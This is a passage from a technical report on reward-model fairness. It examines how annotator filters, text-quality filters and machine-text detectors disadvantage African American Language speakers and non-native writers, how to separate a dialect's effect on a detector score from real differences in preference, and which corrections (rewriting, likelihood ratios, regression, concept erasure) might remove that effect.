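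Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew who was spamming. They created 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 two-option questions with five answers each. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how much annotators spammed. The average correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE, and the correlations were similar in both groups. But the correlation within the minority group would not change if a method lowered every member's score by the same amount, which is the error that matters most for a filter with one cutoff.

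NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's true answers, while MACE and the other older methods became less accurate for the minority as the groups disagreed more. Raising the spam rate from 0 to 25% reduced NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority by about 4% on average.

The method fails when a group is too small. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five answers per question gave 92% accuracy for the minority's views. When it made up 10%, even 15 answers per question gave lower accuracy. If five annotators were chosen at random for each question, about 59% of questions would have no answer from a group that makes up 10% of annotators, compared with 16% for a group that makes up 30%. Recruiting more people from the small group would help more than collecting more answers from everyone.

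Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data by training classifiers to predict how different demographic groups rate politeness and offensiveness. NUTMEG improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suspect that opinions on offensiveness did not vary systematically between the groups they used.

To protect dialect speakers, a developer would need to know or infer each annotator's language community. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping people by their behaviour when this information is missing, but did not test this. Their model also assumes that everyone in a group shares one true answer, so an AAL speaker who disagrees with most other AAL speakers would still look like a spammer.

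### Text filters and opposite errors

Developers often filter text before any annotator sees an answer, when they select web documents to train the language model they will later turn into a reward model. *AboutMe* (2024), an early study of ten such filters, describes two designs. One scores documents by their similarity to a reference collection that the developer considers high-quality. The other applies rules about features such as length, repetition and the frequency of common English words.

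Thirteen of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested favoured mainstream white English over AAL. Two of the other three included Wikipedia in their high-quality reference text, so formal reference text does not always produce a bias against AAL.

Their counts can also be used to estimate what one filter removed. Before a list of blocked words was applied, C4 had about 395 million documents, and a classifier labelled 447,032 of them as AAL. Afterwards it had 365 million, with 280,604 labelled as AAL. The list therefore removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of those labelled as AAL. Some of this was intended, since the list removed many texts that AAL speakers judged inappropriate or stereotyped. The classifier also mislabels many documents, so the 37% is approximate.

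Machine-text detectors often make the opposite error. Language models tend to write predictable text, so many of these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which can also lower perplexity, so a detector could remove their messages. AAL usually raises perplexity, so a quality filter that rejects high-perplexity text could remove messages from AAL speakers. Using both the detector and the filter could remove messages from both groups.

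The best-known evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested detectors of machine-written text on essays written by people (2023; also a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). The detectors labelled more than half of the essays from an English test for non-native speakers as machine-written, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT made the non-native writers' word choices sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of their essays. When the word choices in the American essays were simplified, the detectors flagged more of them.

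Turnitin, which sells such a detector, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Even if this is right, it offers little reassurance about users of an assistant, because most messages and written explanations are probably shorter than that.

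Newer tests suggest that the problem persists but depends heavily on the detector. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 test by Stowe and colleagues in which English learners' essays were more likely to be labeled machine-written across 16 systems. The paper also warns that such gaps may partly reflect the conditions people write under. For example, if exam essays follow strict conventions, a detector may react to those conventions rather than the writer's background.

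A stronger comparison changes the language but keeps the writer and content the same. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, did this with 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, each paired with a professional edit by a native speaker. The table shows, for five of the 13 detectors, the percentage of documents wrongly labelled as machine-written. It covers only documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT became widely used, because people almost certainly wrote those themselves.

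| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same editing made MAGE less likely to flag a text and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to. A developer therefore cannot assume that more standard English will always look more human to a detector. Park and colleagues applied one fixed cutoff to every detector, which may explain the extreme flagging rates, so the changes in those rates are more informative than the rates themselves. The change in score was large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors. The documents came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and most were academic papers or application essays, which differ greatly from chat messages.

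None of these results are about dialect speakers. *BAID* (2025) is a benchmark designed to fill this gap, and it includes texts in AAL, Singaporean English and SAE. The Singaporean English texts come from a separate collection, so differences in topic or genre could affect comparisons with that variety.

### The exclusion loop

These filters could be part of a feedback loop. A filter removes dialect speakers more often than others, so the next reward model learns less from them and predicts their choices less accurately. They then disagree with the model more often, and a filter that treats disagreement as low quality removes more of them.

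Researchers have shown that text filters remove AAL documents disproportionately. They have also shown that behaviour filters remove honest annotators who disagree, but not that these annotators are more often dialect speakers. Filters may matter less than the choice of sources. Deas and colleagues found that most filters were more likely to keep transcripts of AAL conversations than AAL tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online.

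There is also evidence for part of the second link, from missing opinions to worse predictions. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (Balayn and Bozzon, 2019) trained a simple classifier on the majority's toxicity ratings of Wikipedia comments. The classifier was least accurate for the annotators who disagreed with the majority most. A second classifier, trained on individual opinions and facts about the annotators, had more even accuracy across levels of disagreement but less even accuracy across groups defined by age, gender and education. The experiment discarded minority opinions by majority vote and did not remove people, so it supports the link only indirectly.

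The last step in the argument is that a less accurate reward model leads to more flags. The only support for it so far is the earlier calculation, in which a detector flagged about 2% of SAE writers and 15% of AAL writers, even though both groups had the same preferences.

If a developer removes annotators at these rates and AAL writers start as 10% of the pool, their share falls to 8.8% after one round. If the developer keeps filtering the same pool without adding anyone, their share falls to 5.2% after five rounds, even if the model never gets worse. If the developer recruits a fresh pool each time, the share stays at 8.8% unless the loss of data makes the next model less accurate for AAL writers. The loop gets worse on its own only if that drop in accuracy is large enough, and nobody appears to have measured it.

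A developer may also fail to notice the loop. Balayn and Bozzon point out that both of their classifiers would have looked unbiased if the test data had come only from people who usually agreed with the majority. Testing a reward model on choices by annotators who passed the filter creates the same problem.

Measuring the whole loop would require the answers of the people who were removed and the language varieties they use. Fleisig and colleagues found that datasets rarely keep those answers. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine reports of 2,667 annotation tasks in research papers from 2018 to 2025. Only 24% of the reports gave the annotators' language proficiency, which is less specific than dialect.

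## How to tell a language effect from a difference in values

When a dialect speaker gets a high detector score, the operator needs to know whether the person's language or preferences raised it. The language effect is the change in the score when someone rewrites a text in another language variety without changing its meaning. The value effect is the change in the score when the user's preferences differ but the variety stays the same. A useful detector has a large value effect and a language effect close to zero.

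### Community, language variety and values

A causal diagram shows which quantities influence which others. This one has four quantities: a person's community, their language variety, their values and the detector's score. Values here include anything a person wants from an answer, such as its length, tone or moral stance. Four arrows connect the quantities:

- community → language variety
- community → values
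- language variety → score
- values → score

People who grow up among AAL speakers are more likely to write in AAL, and their similar experiences may also give them similar preferences. Language variety affects the score through wording, for example by raising perplexity or lowering rewards, while values affect it through what the user requests and chooses.

Language variety and values can therefore be correlated even if neither influences the other. Part of the difference in average score between AAL and SAE writers may be the language effect, which is the influence of language variety itself on the score. The rest comes from community, which influences both the variety people write in and the values that affect their scores. This second part would remain even if the detector ignored wording completely.

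The arrows from community describe tendencies with many exceptions. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 80% of African Americans speak AAL, and adds that some AAL speakers are not African American. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on rewriting SAE text in AAL, notes that speakers partly choose which dialect features to use. How many they use varies with region, age, gender and social setting. An operator therefore can't infer a user's language variety from their race, or their values from their language variety.

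A user's values and topic can also influence which language variety they write in. A person who wants answers in AAL may write in AAL for that reason. Some African American speakers use AAL features to subtly emphasize race when they discuss a subject related to it. Rewriting such a message in SAE could remove part of its meaning, in which case the change in score would not be purely a language effect.

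### Three reasons for a flag

A reward model may predict a user's preferences poorly because it misreads their dialect, even when those preferences are ordinary. In "My landlord be charging me late fees", *be* marks a repeated action. A model that misses this may give too high a score to an answer about a single late fee. If the tenant is flagged, an operator would be right to suspect that the model serves them poorly, but wrong to conclude that their preferences are unusual. Asking the tenant what kind of answer they like would not solve the problem.

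The model may also interpret the text correctly but lower the reward because of its form. If it penalizes both answers equally, its predictions don't change, but the tenant's score can still rise, as happens with the energy score. Finally, the user may want something that few of the original annotators wanted, which is the case the detector is meant to find.

An operator could tell a language effect from a difference in values by rewriting a user's prompts, and both answers to each, in SAE and running the reward model again. The table gives invented results for three AAL writers who each made 100 choices.

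| Reason for the flag | Correct predictions in AAL | Correct predictions in SAE | Average reward in AAL | Average reward in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads AAL | 65 | 78 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The model penalizes AAL | 78 | 78 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The user wants something different | 57 | 57 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Real cases will be harder to classify, because an uneven penalty also causes wrong predictions and can look like misreading. Rewriting the text in SAE does not correct errors caused by unusual values, so the comparison would still distinguish unusual values from the other two causes. All three can also affect the same user.

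### What AAL speakers want from a chatbot

There is some reason to expect values to vary with language variety, so an operator can't assume that every difference in average score between varieties is a language effect. Mire and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues, who in 2024 collected preferences from a more diverse group of people and challenged the idea that preference data from dominant speech communities generalizes to underrepresented regions. But Mire and colleagues add that such efforts have focused on geography, and that researchers have studied AAL and other varieties linked to social groups much less.

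Whether groups differ also depends on the question: modelling them separately helped Ivey and colleagues predict ratings of politeness but not of offensiveness.

Finch and colleagues directly studied whether AAL speakers like a chatbot that uses AAL. They took 100 dialogues about customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship, and had three language models rewrite the chatbot's turns at three strengths of AAL. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAL and used it often rated the results. The SAE chatbot had the best average score on every characteristic, and it led substantially in trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Ratings tended to fall as the amount of AAL increased.

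The result was different when eight students rated spoken versions of the chatbot. They preferred an African American voice to a standard American one, and the best combination was an African American voice with SAE wording. They still rated the African American voice with a little AAL in the wording as warmer and more similar to themselves than the standard voice with SAE wording. The same community can therefore have different preferences for text and speech.

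The ratings do not show that AAL speakers dislike written AAL, because the students may have been rejecting a poor imitation of it. They commented that most of the models wrote like a young man, although the intended persona was a middle-aged woman. The strongest versions relied heavily on respelled words, which Finch and colleagues suspect made them exaggerated and offensive. The students also all came from one university and judged finished dialogues they had not taken part in.

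Preferences can also depend on the setting. Cobbina, Teli and Daumé (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked Black Americans in which contexts, if any, they wanted AI tools to produce AAL. Participants tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings and were more interested in AAL in less formal ones. A detector that assumed AAL speakers always or never want AAL would therefore be wrong in some situations.

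Even a real difference between groups is weak evidence about one person. Suppose the reward model poorly covers 10% of SAE writers and 30% of AAL writers. An AAL writer is then three times as likely as an SAE writer to be poorly covered, but a detector that flagged every AAL writer would be wrong about 70% of them.

### Why average scores mix the two effects

Take the same two groups, and suppose that the detector gives an average score of 1.0 to SAE writers with typical preferences. Atypical preferences, meaning those that the reward model covers poorly, add 0.6 to the score, and writing in AAL adds 0.5. These numbers are invented. The average is 1.06 for SAE writers and 1.68 for AAL writers, a gap of 0.62. In general,

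gap = *L* + (*q*ᴀ − *q*ₛ) × *V*

where *L* is the language effect, *V* is the value effect, and *q*ᴀ and *q*ₛ are the shares of AAL and SAE writers with atypical preferences. In the example, the language effect contributes 0.5, and the different shares contribute 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

An operator who sees only the gap in average scores cannot calculate the two effects from it. A detector with no language effect and a value effect of 3.1 would produce the same gap of 0.62. A biased detector can also produce no gap. If the value effect were 0.6 and writing in AAL lowered the score by 0.12, the gap would be zero, but the detector would be less likely to find poorly covered users who write in AAL.

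Rewriting avoids this problem by comparing each text with another version of itself:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*S*(AAL version of text *i*) − *S*(SAE version of text *i*)]

*S* is the detector's score and *n* is the number of texts. Both versions of a text share the same user, request and preferences, so differences in values cancel. In the example, the average is 0.5 whatever the share of users with atypical preferences. Yang's comparisons of matched texts rely on the same principle.

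Rewriting can itself change a score, for example by making a text longer or less fluent. A study should therefore also reword the SAE texts, keeping them in SAE, and measure that effect separately. Finch and colleagues took a similar precaution with their SAE chatbot. They had a language model rewrite its turns in SAE, with the same kind of instruction that produced the AAL versions, rather than use the original dialogue.

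### Crossing language variety with preferences

A test must measure the effect of values as well as the effect of language, because a score that never changes would show no language effect. The full test crosses two language varieties with two kinds of preference, which gives four groups.

Each group asks the question about late fees in SAE or AAL and then chooses answers. Users with typical preferences choose short answers that name the relevant law, and users with atypical preferences choose long, sympathetic answers about talking to the landlord. The detector must receive some evidence of these preferences, because it gives identical questions identical scores.

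The table gives invented average scores for a detector with a threshold of 1.4.

| Language variety | Typical preferences | Atypical preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard variety | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Dialect | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The language effect is the difference between the rows, which is 0.5 in both columns (1.5 − 1.0 and 2.1 − 1.6). The value effect is the difference between the columns, which is 0.6 in both rows (1.6 − 1.0 and 2.1 − 1.5). The detector therefore responds slightly more strongly to values than to language. But the average dialect speaker with typical preferences scores 1.5, which is above the threshold, so the detector flags them even though the reward model covers them.

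The effects need not be the same in every row and column. The interaction measures how much the value effect changes with language variety:

(2.1 − 1.5) − (1.6 − 1.0) = 0

If dialect speakers with atypical preferences averaged 1.6 instead of 2.1, the interaction would be −0.5. The value effect would still be 0.6 in the standard variety but only 0.1 in the dialect. The detector would give most dialect speakers high scores and barely distinguish between those with typical and atypical preferences.

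Xia and colleagues propose a similar pair of requirements for confidence scores. The scores of two answers should differ by no more than a small amount ε if the answers have the same meaning, and by more than ε if they don't. In a simulation, they tested an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question, not the answer. Its calibration error was only 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, but its sensitivity to the answer's meaning was zero. A detector could likewise do well on standard measures without responding to what an individual user wants.

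Their measures use absolute differences and standard deviations, so they do not show whether scores rise or fall. Estimating the language effect requires knowing the direction of the change, because only a consistent shift remains after averaging over a user's messages.

### Which error rates to report

Average scores do not show how many people a detector flags, because users in each group vary. Suppose that their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 around the averages in the example. The chance of a flag in a group with average score μ is then

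P(flag) = 1 − Φ((1.4 − μ) / 0.3)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. This gives the error rates in the table. The last column assumes that 10% of users in each variety have atypical preferences.

| Language variety | Covered users flagged | Poorly covered users missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard variety | 9% | 25% | 48% |
| Dialect | 63% | 1% | 15% |

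A study should report all three figures for each variety. Operators can use the share of correct flags to judge how far to trust a flag, but that share also depends on how common atypical preferences are. The overall flag rate cannot replace these figures, because a higher rate in one variety might reflect real differences in preference.

AUROC can hide the problem because it measures only how well the detector ranks users with atypical preferences above users with typical ones. Adding 0.5 to every dialect speaker's score doesn't change how dialect speakers rank against each other, so AUROC in this example is 92 within each variety. If a study combined four groups of equal size, AUROC would fall to 86, which would show that something was wrong but not that dialect speakers received most of the false flags.

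### VALUE, Multi-VALUE and PhonATe

The test depends on good matched pairs. If a rewrite is unnatural or changes the meaning, the measured language effect includes the detector's response to that mistake. Researchers often use programs to produce the dialect versions because this is cheap and lets them control which features change.

VALUE applies grammatical rules from linguists' descriptions of AAL. For example, it leaves out *are* in "We better than before", drops the possessive ending in "Rolanda bed" and uses two negatives for one negation in "He don't have no camera". Three AAL speakers from Atlanta checked its rules on 2,556 pairs of sentences. A majority accepted at least 91.4% of the changes for each of the ten rules they tested.

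Unanimous acceptance was much less common. All three speakers accepted 85.3% of the dropped possessives but only 57.9% of the changes made by the lowest-scoring rule, which turns "There is some milk in the fridge" into "It's some milk in the fridge" or a version with *dey*. One of the three therefore rejected about a third of those changes. Overall, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance.

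In early rounds, the speakers disagreed more about what would be socially acceptable to say in certain settings than about grammar, so the researchers added a separate ten-point scale for social acceptability. The 91.4% figure therefore means that the words and their order made sense to most of the judges, not that people would write that way to an assistant.

The figure also applies to single changes, and a long answer can contain many. If 95% of changes are acceptable and errors are independent, a passage with ten changes has about a 60% chance of being error-free.

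The researchers also had AAL speakers build a more reliable test set by confirming the program's version or writing their own. Speakers wrote their own for 21% of the items in MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, and 48% of those in QQP, a set of questions from Quora. The rule for *there is* and *there are* had changed 63% of the QQP items, so the speakers' low opinion of that rule may explain some of the difference. The QQP figure matters for a detector because questions are closer than MNLI's sentence pairs to what people send an assistant.

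However, a classifier's accuracy on film reviews was similar for the two kinds of text, at 92.4% on the program's AAL and 92.0% on the versions that speakers had confirmed or written, compared with 94.6% in SAE. This supports using VALUE to estimate losses in accuracy. It gives less support for using VALUE to test detectors that score how unusual a text is, because unnatural wording may affect their scores even when a classifier handles it well.

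*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to 189 grammatical features and 50 varieties of English. Seventy-two speakers checked 92 of the rules. By majority vote, they accepted more than 95% of the changes for 74 of those rules and at least 81% for each of the others. But there is little validation for AAL, because only one of the 72 spoke urban AAL.

Accuracy was lower when speakers checked complete questions, at 82.7% for Chicano English and 66.1% for Indian English, which has more features for the program to insert. The speakers then corrected the questions. BERT, a small language model, scored 77.2 on the original SAE questions, 70.8 on the program's Indian English versions and 72.3 on the corrected ones. The program's text therefore made the drop in score look about 30% larger than it was. For Chicano English, the program's and the corrected versions gave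 nearly the same result.

PhonATe, a 2024 program by Deas and colleagues, respells words to reflect AAL pronunciation. Mire and colleagues report that AAL-speaking linguistics students rated its versions of social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning and 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues ran PhonATe on text that VALUE had already changed, so their AAL items contain changes from both.

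Many AAL speakers do use such spellings online. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) examined 31 respellings in tweets, including "brotha" and "iont" for "I don't". Thirty were at least as common in the language that a statistical model associated with African American users as in other tweets, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. But people may write differently when they ask an assistant about a landlord. The low ratings for heavily respelled AAL in Finch and colleagues' experiment also complicate the test, because a lower reward for an answer with many respellings may partly match AAL speakers' own preferences.

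### What rule-made dialect leaves out

Multi-VALUE leaves out vocabulary because its designers could not describe it with general rules. VALUE includes a list of 1,988 word pairs learned from tweets, such as "prolly" for "probably", and picks at random when a word has several AAL equivalents. The speakers checked only the grammatical rules. A speaker chooses words to fit the listener and subject, and some pairs, such as "beefing" for "arguing", may differ in tone as well as dialect.

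Like Multi-VALUE, VALUE inserts features more densely than many people use them, because it is designed to make as many changes as it can. Its rules can apply where they should not, for instance by removing the *'s* from a brand name such as Reese's Pieces. The linguistic sources mostly describe speech, so their spelling may not match how speakers write. The Atlanta speakers objected to *dey* for *there are*, and some suggested *dey're*. Matched texts can have these faults despite high embedding similarity, which measures closeness in meaning rather than naturalness.

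Language models can produce more varied dialect text, but they may change the content. VALUE compared its rules with STRAP, a model that rewrites text in another style, and found that STRAP sometimes invented or deleted important details. In the four-group test, a rewrite could drop the request for a short answer, and the resulting change in preference would look like an effect of dialect. Newer models may preserve meaning better, but speakers of the dialect would still need to check the results.

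Starting from real AAL avoids some of these problems. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) collected AAL tweets and paired them with SAE versions that express the same intent. Their collection supplied most of the human pairs in Mire and colleagues' study, and the penalty on AAL was much less consistent on the human pairs than on rule-made text. The AAL in these pairs is natural, but any awkwardness from rewriting is now in the SAE. Tweets also don't come with a pair of answers to choose from, so they can't be used to detect a value effect.

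### What a sound dataset would need

A better dataset would contain questions that people want to ask an assistant. AAL speakers who also write in SAE could write each question in both varieties, starting with AAL for half of the questions and SAE for the other half to balance the effects of translation. Other speakers from several regions and age groups should then judge meaning, grammar and naturalness separately, and say whether they would write that way to an assistant.

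The same people should choose between the same two answers twice, first with both in Standard American English and then with both in African American Language. Their choice may change after the rewriting, because some people care about the dialect of an answer. When it does, the pair shows a preference about language and should not be used as a matched pair to measure the language effect. A separate set of pairs, with one answer in each variety, could measure that preference directly.

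The dataset also needs enough people with typical and atypical preferences in each variety. Researchers could identify both groups from their answers to a separate set of questions, preferably by comparing those answers with the original annotators' choices. If they relied on the reward model's prediction errors in AAL, they could mistake people whose language the model handles poorly for people with unusual preferences. They should also mark, rather than delete, the choices of participants who fail a quality filter, since the filter may remove the users the detector is supposed to find.

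Each person's record should include which language varieties they use and in what settings. Finch and colleagues asked students whether they grew up around AAL, how often they used it and with whom. These questions are more informative than asking only about race, and would let researchers check whether the effects vary within the AAL-speaking community.

A small dataset would leave the error rates too uncertain. With 100 covered dialect speakers, a measured false-flag rate of 63% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and with 400 the margin is about five. Eight hundred participants, 400 with typical preferences and 400 with atypical preferences, would fill all four groups at that size if each person wrote in both varieties.

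## Correcting the score for language variety

An operator who has measured a language effect can try to remove it from the user's text, the score, the model's internal representation or the training data. Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes, such as recognizing unfamiliar DNA or training multilingual assistants, so we can only infer how well they would work in a detector.

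### Rewriting into the standard variety

The most direct correction is to rewrite the text in Standard American English (SAE) before scoring it. For example, "My landlord be charging me late fees" becomes "My landlord regularly charges me late fees", and the detector calculates perplexity or reward from the new version.

The nearest test is the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, in which rewards for answers translated into English agreed with GPT-4o's choices about as often as random guesses would. The researchers suspect that translation distorted the answers. However, they had selected the pairs using a reward calculated from untranslated answers, which probably put the translated ones at a disadvantage.

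Pairing the untranslated answers with English prompts worked better, but those prompts were the originals, which the researchers had machine-translated to make the other versions. An operator who translates a real user's message would have only a translation, and might gain less.

Rewriting AAL in SAE changes fewer words than translating German, so it may cause less distortion, but a small mistake can still change the meaning. If the rewriter turns "be charging" into "is charging", the message no longer describes a repeated action, and the detector scores the misreading that the rewrite was meant to prevent.

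The operator should also rewrite everyone's messages, including those already in SAE. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity, so rewriting only the AAL messages could give their writers unusually low scores and hide the poorly covered users among them.

Even perfect rewriting removes any preference about the dialect itself. Suppose a user always picks an answer in AAL over one in SAE with the same content. After rewriting, the two answers are identical, so the reward model gives each a probability of one half, and every choice adds 0.69 to the user's record. With the threshold of 0.8 from the first example detector, the user is never flagged, however many times they make this choice.

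### Subtracting what a background model expects

A detector based on the probability of a text can compare two models instead of using one. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the score

LLR(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*)

The model *p* is trained on the familiar data, and the background model *p*₀ captures only general features of the text. A low ratio *p*/*p*₀ marks a text as unusual. If dialect lowers a message's probability by the same factor under both models, the ratio does not change.

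The table gives invented values for messages of 20 tokens. AAL wording lowers the log-likelihood under the familiar-data model by 0.5 nats per token, or 10 nats per message.

| Message | log *p* | log *p*₀ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request in SAE | −40 | −50 | 10 |
| Ordinary request in AAL | −50 | −60 | 10 |
| Unusual request in SAE | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Ordinary request in AAL, background model knows AAL | −50 | −53 | 3 |

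The familiar-data model alone gives −50 to both the ordinary AAL request and the unusual SAE request. The ratio separates them only if the background model lowers the score for AAL by the same amount as the familiar-data model. In the last row, the background model lowers it by only 3, so 7 of the 10 remains in the ratio and the ordinary request looks unusual again. A background model that predicts AAL well is therefore a poor choice.

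Ren and colleagues developed the method to recognize DNA sequences from bacteria that were missing from the training data. The probability of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the bases G and C, which varies from 16.5% to 75% between bacteria. They trained the background model on copies of the training data with random letters replaced, typically 10% to 20% of them. Using the ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6 to 75.5. The gain was much larger for images, where the AUROC rose from 8.9 to 99.4. A model trained on pictures of clothing had assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing because the digit images contain more black background.

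The method depends on both models capturing the background equally well. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) lists this requirement and the extra training as drawbacks. The requirement may not hold for dialect, because randomly altering SAE produces typing errors rather than AAL grammar. A model trained on such text learns to give odd characters a higher probability, so it would probably give AAL spellings a higher probability than the main model does. Part of the dialect's effect on the score would then remain.

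Instead of training a special background model, a developer can use the language model as it was before fine-tuning. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the likelihood ratio between a model fine-tuned on familiar text and the same model before fine-tuning. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio perfectly separated familiar newsgroup posts from unfamiliar film review sentences. For a preference detector, the familiar text would be the annotators' prompts. If these contain less AAL than the web does, fine-tuning could lower the probability that the model assigns to AAL, which is the situation in the last row of the table.

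The ratio also worked badly on short questions, and most messages to an assistant are short. The researchers therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question, then scored the question and answer together. When they asked a model tuned for mathematics whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them. An odd answer like this helps reveal that the question is unfamiliar to the model. An assistant usually answers in SAE, so scoring the answer might also reduce the effect of the user's dialect, but the researchers did not test dialects.

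### Regressing the score on a dialect measure

Another correction predicts each user's score from a measure of dialect and keeps only what the prediction leaves unexplained:

*S*ᵢ = *a* + *b* *D*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

*S*ᵢ is the score of user *i*, *D*ᵢ is the dialect measure and *e*ᵢ is the remainder, which becomes the corrected score. *D*ᵢ could be perplexity, a classifier's output or the density of AAL features in the user's messages.

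If the groups' preferences also differ, the slope *b* includes more than the language effect. In the example from the previous section, writing in AAL adds 0.5 to a score, but the average scores differ by 0.62 because more AAL writers have atypical preferences. If *D* is 1 for AAL and 0 for SAE, the slope equals this difference, so regression subtracts 0.12 too much from every AAL writer's score. The table shows the results with the same threshold (1.4) and standard deviation (0.3) as before.

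| Group and correction | Covered users flagged | Poorly covered users missed |
|---|---|---|
| SAE writers | 9% | 25% |
| AAL writers, no correction | 63% | 1% |
| AAL writers, subtracting 0.62 | 4% | 39% |
| AAL writers, subtracting 0.50 | 9% | 25% |

Regression gives the two groups equal average scores, even though AAL writers are three times as likely to be poorly covered in this example, so the detector misses more of the poorly covered AAL writers than it did before. The operator can avoid this by estimating the slope from matched pairs, where preferences stay the same, and subtracting 0.50.

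Perplexity is a risky choice for the dialect measure because it also rises when a message asks for something rare. Regressing on it would lower the scores of people with unusual requests, whatever variety they use. An imprecise measure, on the other hand, removes too little of the language effect. If a fifth of the variation in a dialect measure is random error, the estimated slope shrinks by a fifth, so 0.1 of a 0.5 language effect remains in the corrected score.

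Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, show how much an adjustment can change a result. They studied whether preference training makes a chat model more likely to match its user's variety. In the raw comparison for a 32-billion-parameter model, training appeared to favour matching AAL and Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) over matching British and Australian spelling, by 0.031 nats per token. After they adjusted for each reply's length and its probability before preference training, the difference reversed, to 0.012 in favour of the spellings. Training had raised the probability of previously unlikely replies far more in this model than in the others.

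The adjusted effect was in the same direction in all ten model families. But Kou and colleagues chose that analysis after preregistering a different one, which showed a clearly positive effect in only two families. A detector's operator would also have to choose between regressions that give different results.

A single slope may not fit every conversation either. Yang found that the effect of AAL prompts on rewards changed sign between programming and planning problems, so subtracting one constant would reduce the error on some tasks and increase it on others.

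### Removing the dialect direction

Linear concept erasure changes a model's hidden states so that a linear classifier can no longer recover a chosen trait from them. In its simplest form, a developer calculates the average hidden state of AAL texts and of SAE texts, takes the direction *u* from one to the other, scaled to length 1, and removes each text's position along it:

*h*′ = *h* − *u* *u*ᵀ(*h* − μ)

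Here *h* is the original hidden state and μ is the overall mean. The two varieties then have the same average hidden state. A linear classifier trained on the transformed states with a standard loss can do no better than one that gives every text the same probability of being AAL.

Erasure could help two of the detectors described earlier. Mahalanobis distance would no longer include the shift in the dialect direction, which added 16 to the squared distance in the earlier example. If a reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, erasure would also remove the average penalty on AAL.

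Yang's classifier distinguished AAL from SAE at least 99% of the time, so there is a direction to remove, although Yang did not try removing it. Feeding the models one character at a time did not close the accuracy gaps or hide the direction. The classifier was still right more than 86% of the time in every model.

Erasure carries the same risk as regression if the developer estimates the direction from different people's messages. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for dialect and one for wanting an informal answer. In the sample, AAL writers average 0.2 higher on dialect and 0.1 higher on informality, because more of them want informal answers. The estimated direction then combines the two traits. An SAE writer at 0 on dialect and 0.5 on informality ends up at −0.2 and 0.4 after erasure. Erasure has weakened this writer's real preference for informal answers and changed their dialect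 coordinate, although they never wrote in AAL.

With matched pairs, the average difference would be 0.2 on dialect and 0 on informality, so the preference for informality would stay at 0.5. A preference for answers in AAL would still disappear, because the correction would leave the reward model with little to distinguish answers in AAL from other answers.

Erasure also removes only linear information. Two varieties can have equal averages and still differ in their spread or in combinations of features, and any reward model layers after the erasure could use those differences. Erasure cannot correct a misreading either. If the model never represented *be* as marking a repeated action, removing a direction does not add that meaning.

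### Comparing answers in the same variety

If a detector has a user's choices between answers, it can limit comparisons to pairs of answers in the same variety and use the difference between their rewards. Any amount that dialect adds to or subtracts from both rewards equally then cancels out.

*CROCO* provides some evidence that such comparisons remain useful. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model whose preference training was entirely in English. For each prompt, a chat model wrote 64 answers in the prompt's language. The researchers paired the highest-reward answer with one about two standard deviations below the average, and trained the chat model to prefer the former. After joint training on seven languages, a 9-billion-parameter chat model matched or exceeded its original average score in six of them. A language model judge also preferred the chat model's new answers in all seven,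 with win rates between 53.8% and 58.4%. Rankings within a language were thus good enough to train on, but the study covered only European languages and no dialects.

Putting both answers in AAL does not guarantee a correct ranking. Mire and colleagues measured their four-point drop in accuracy on such pairs. For the prompt "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?", a reward model scored an answer that offered emotional support and suggested a veterinarian above a refusal to help when both were in SAE, but reversed the ranking when both were in AAL, which a uniform penalty cannot explain.

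The method also needs both answers in a pair to be in the same variety. If a user chooses between an AAL answer and an SAE answer, the operator must discard the choice or rewrite one of the answers. Either way, the detector loses the evidence about whether the user wants answers in AAL.

### Training on more varieties

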